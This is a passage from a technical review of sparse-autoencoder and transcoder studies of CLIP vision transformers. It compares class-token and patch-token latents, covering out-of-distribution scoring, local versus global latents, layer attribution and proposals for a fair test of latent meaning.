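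The near-zero overlap between core sets shows that different classes have different combinations of latents, but not that single latents stand for single classes. Each core set contains five per cent of the 7,680 latents, or 384, so the thousand sets have 384,000 places in total and each latent belongs to 50 of them on average. Oh and colleagues measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of 384 would share about 19 latents, a similarity of roughly 0.026, which would also look like zero on a heat map.

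The combinations are still informative. Unfamiliar images activated the core latents of the class that the model predicted for them, but less strongly than real members of the class did. Oh and colleagues turned this into a score. They scaled the class's average core activations to sum to one, giving a profile Q, did the same for the new image to get P, and calculated

D = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i).

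If Q is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an image has the same profile, D is 0. For an image with the flatter profile (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), D is about 0.23. The model predicts the same class for both images, but the second is less typical of that class.

With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet images, the method wrongly accepted an average of 40.96 per cent of unfamiliar images across five datasets. The best of twelve other methods wrongly accepted 43.40 per cent, but it scored slightly higher on a measure that covers all thresholds, with 87.60 per cent against 87.26. The class token therefore contains information about how well an image fits its predicted class, and a sparse code preserves that information. But methods without a sparse code recover it nearly as well. Oh and colleagues did not interpret single latents or repeat the test on patch tokens, so their results can't show that the class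 token's latents are more meaningful than those of patch tokens.

### Local and global latents in patches

A latent on a patch can respond to that patch or to the image around it. Ro and colleagues call this the latent's information scope and measure it by comparing two overlapping crops of a slightly enlarged photograph, one shifted diagonally by one patch. The pixels in the overlap are identical, but each patch has a new position in the grid and slightly different surroundings. If a latent responds to local content, its activation should stay with the same pixels.

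For each latent, they take the five images that activate it most and map its activation in each crop over the patches the two crops share. They scale each map to sum to one and compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved times the distance it moves. They divide the result by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images to get the contextual dependency score.

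In a ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If all of a latent's activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for this model at 0.14 and call latents below it local and latents above it global. Of the model's 24,576 latents, 17,329 were local and 7,247 were global.

The score measures how much a latent's location changes, which is not quite the same as how much of the image it reflects. A latent that responds to the lighting of the whole scene and is equally active on every patch would have the same map in both crops, so it would score 0 and count as local. A latent whose location changes only because it is unreliable would count as global.

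In the ViT-B/16, global latents had an average activation of 1.66 on ordinary patches and 83.45 on high-norm ones, while local latents averaged 31.51 and 10.39. This agrees with Darcet and colleagues, who used probes to find image-level information in high-norm tokens. But the measure is circular here, because high-norm tokens themselves change places when the crop shifts, so any latent that is active mainly on them will score as global, whatever it represents. In the ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input, high-norm tokens also activated local latents more than ordinary patches did, which Ro and colleagues link to latents for plain background.

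They then subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left:

| CLIP model | Latents removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| ViT-B/16 | Local | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
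| ViT-L/14 | Global | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| ViT-L/14 | Local | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Global | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the local latents, as expected. More surprisingly, removing the global latents improved classification accuracy in all three models, and in the last model, removing the local latents instead also improved it. The global latents therefore do not hold most of the category information, so "global" does not mean "semantic". The classifier received the average of the patches, which a few very long vectors can dominate, so removing what makes them long may improve accuracy by itself.

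The two groups' importance is also hard to compare because the local group is much larger. The depth probe received the unaltered class token alongside every patch, and that token may have replaced some of the lost global information. In DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP 2, removing the global latents also improved classification at every model size, and removing the local ones generally did less harm in larger models.

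Ro and colleagues trained all these autoencoders on patch tokens only. Their results show that patch tokens hold information of different scope, but include no measurement of the class token for comparison.

### Which layers build the MLP outputs

An autoencoder describes a token at one depth but not how the network produced it. The cross-layer transcoder that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained to imitate CLIP's MLPs describes steps of that computation. In the main version, each layer's code has 12,288 entries, of which the 128 largest stay active.

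If c_i is the contribution of layer i to a rebuilt MLP output ŷ, that layer's share of the credit is

(c_i · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖².

If three layers contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), the output is (4, 0) and the shares are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. The shares always sum to 1, and a negative share means that the layer's contribution opposed the output. By this measure, credit for the class token was spread broadly across layers. For patch tokens, each layer's own code received most of the credit, but the first layer kept a noticeable share at every depth, possibly because edges and textures persist.

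To check that the transcoder is a usable stand-in, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs with it and measured zero-shot accuracy:

| Dataset and model | Original (%) | Class token, all layers (%) | Patches, all layers (%) | All tokens, all layers (%) | All tokens, last five layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 | 62.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 58.57 | 58.82 | 65.56 |
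| COCO, ViT-B/32 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 38.94 | 39.12 | 43.10 |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 42.00 | 42.08 | 43.58 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ViT-B/32 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 | 80.44 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ViT-B/16 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 81.40 | 80.94 | 84.32 |

Replacing the MLPs at the class token barely hurt the model's performance, and replacing the last five MLPs at every token also had little effect. Replacing them at the patch tokens in earlier layers does hurt performance, because small errors there accumulate and spread through attention.

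The class-token result may be weaker support for the transcoder than it looks, because a poor imitation might also have preserved accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the MLPs' direct contributions to the final class token hardly affect accuracy in a larger CLIP model. A useful control would replace each MLP output at the class token with its average over images, but Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report one. They found that replacing all twelve MLPs with transcoders at the class token of the ViT-B/32 changed 10.4 per cent of its predictions on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed the same because the new errors and new correct answers cancelled out.

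They also tested whether a few layers are enough. For each image, they ranked the layers by their share of the last MLP's output, kept the top four contributions and dropped the other eight. At the class token of the ViT-B/32, accuracy went from 80.54 to 80.48 per cent on the ImageNet classes, from 43.26 to 43.00 on COCO and from 61.31 to 60.72 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker than the accuracy suggests, because the KL divergence from the original outputs rose from 0.010 to 0.058, not far below the 0.070 from dropping only the top layer.

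The finding that four layers are enough and the broad spread of credit can both be true, because the ranking of layers differs from image to image. If one image depends on layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 and another on layers 2, 5, 9 and 11, the average over both involves eight layers, although each image depends on only four.

To get a rough idea of what each layer contributes, Chatzoudis and colleagues took a test image of surfing and searched the training images for those with the most similar class-token codes. Early layers retrieved images with similar colours and layout, middle layers those with similar arrangements of people and objects, and the deepest layers other pictures of surfing. The progression is plausible, but they show it for only this one image.

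The transcoder leaves out attention, the only way content passes from the patches to the class token. It sums codes from different layers at the same token position. Suppose the patches build up a representation of a dog over nine layers and attention copies it to the class token in the tenth. The transcoder would attribute the representation to the class token's code in layer 10, not to the nine layers of processing in the patches. The finding that the class token draws on many layers therefore means that its late MLP outputs can be predicted from its own earlier states. Tracing where those states came from would also require decomposing the attention heads, which Chatzoudis and colleagues leave for future work.

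### A common measure of meaning

None of these studies shows that class-token latents are more semantic than patch latents. Fel and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they use one dictionary for all tokens, but they count the latents exclusive to one token type and do not score how meaningful the latents are. Lim and colleagues also use a shared dictionary and score latents by label entropy, but they compute the score over whole images, not separately for class and patch tokens.

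Label entropy would be easy to compute separately for class-token and patch latents, but image labels favour the class token. A patch latent for grass is active in photographs of cows, dogs and footballs, so its label entropy is high even though its meaning is clear. Labels for each patch would favour the patches instead, because a class-token latent for "wedding" matches no single region. A fair test would need both kinds of label, or people who judge each latent's top images without knowing which kind of token the latent came from.

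It would also need equal numbers of class and patch tokens from the same layer, the same number of active latents on each, and a baseline of random directions. The researcher would have to choose between single patch tokens and their average over the image, which gave very different results in the probe studies. Switching off matched latents separately at the class token and at the patches would show whether the more meaningful latents are also the ones the network uses.
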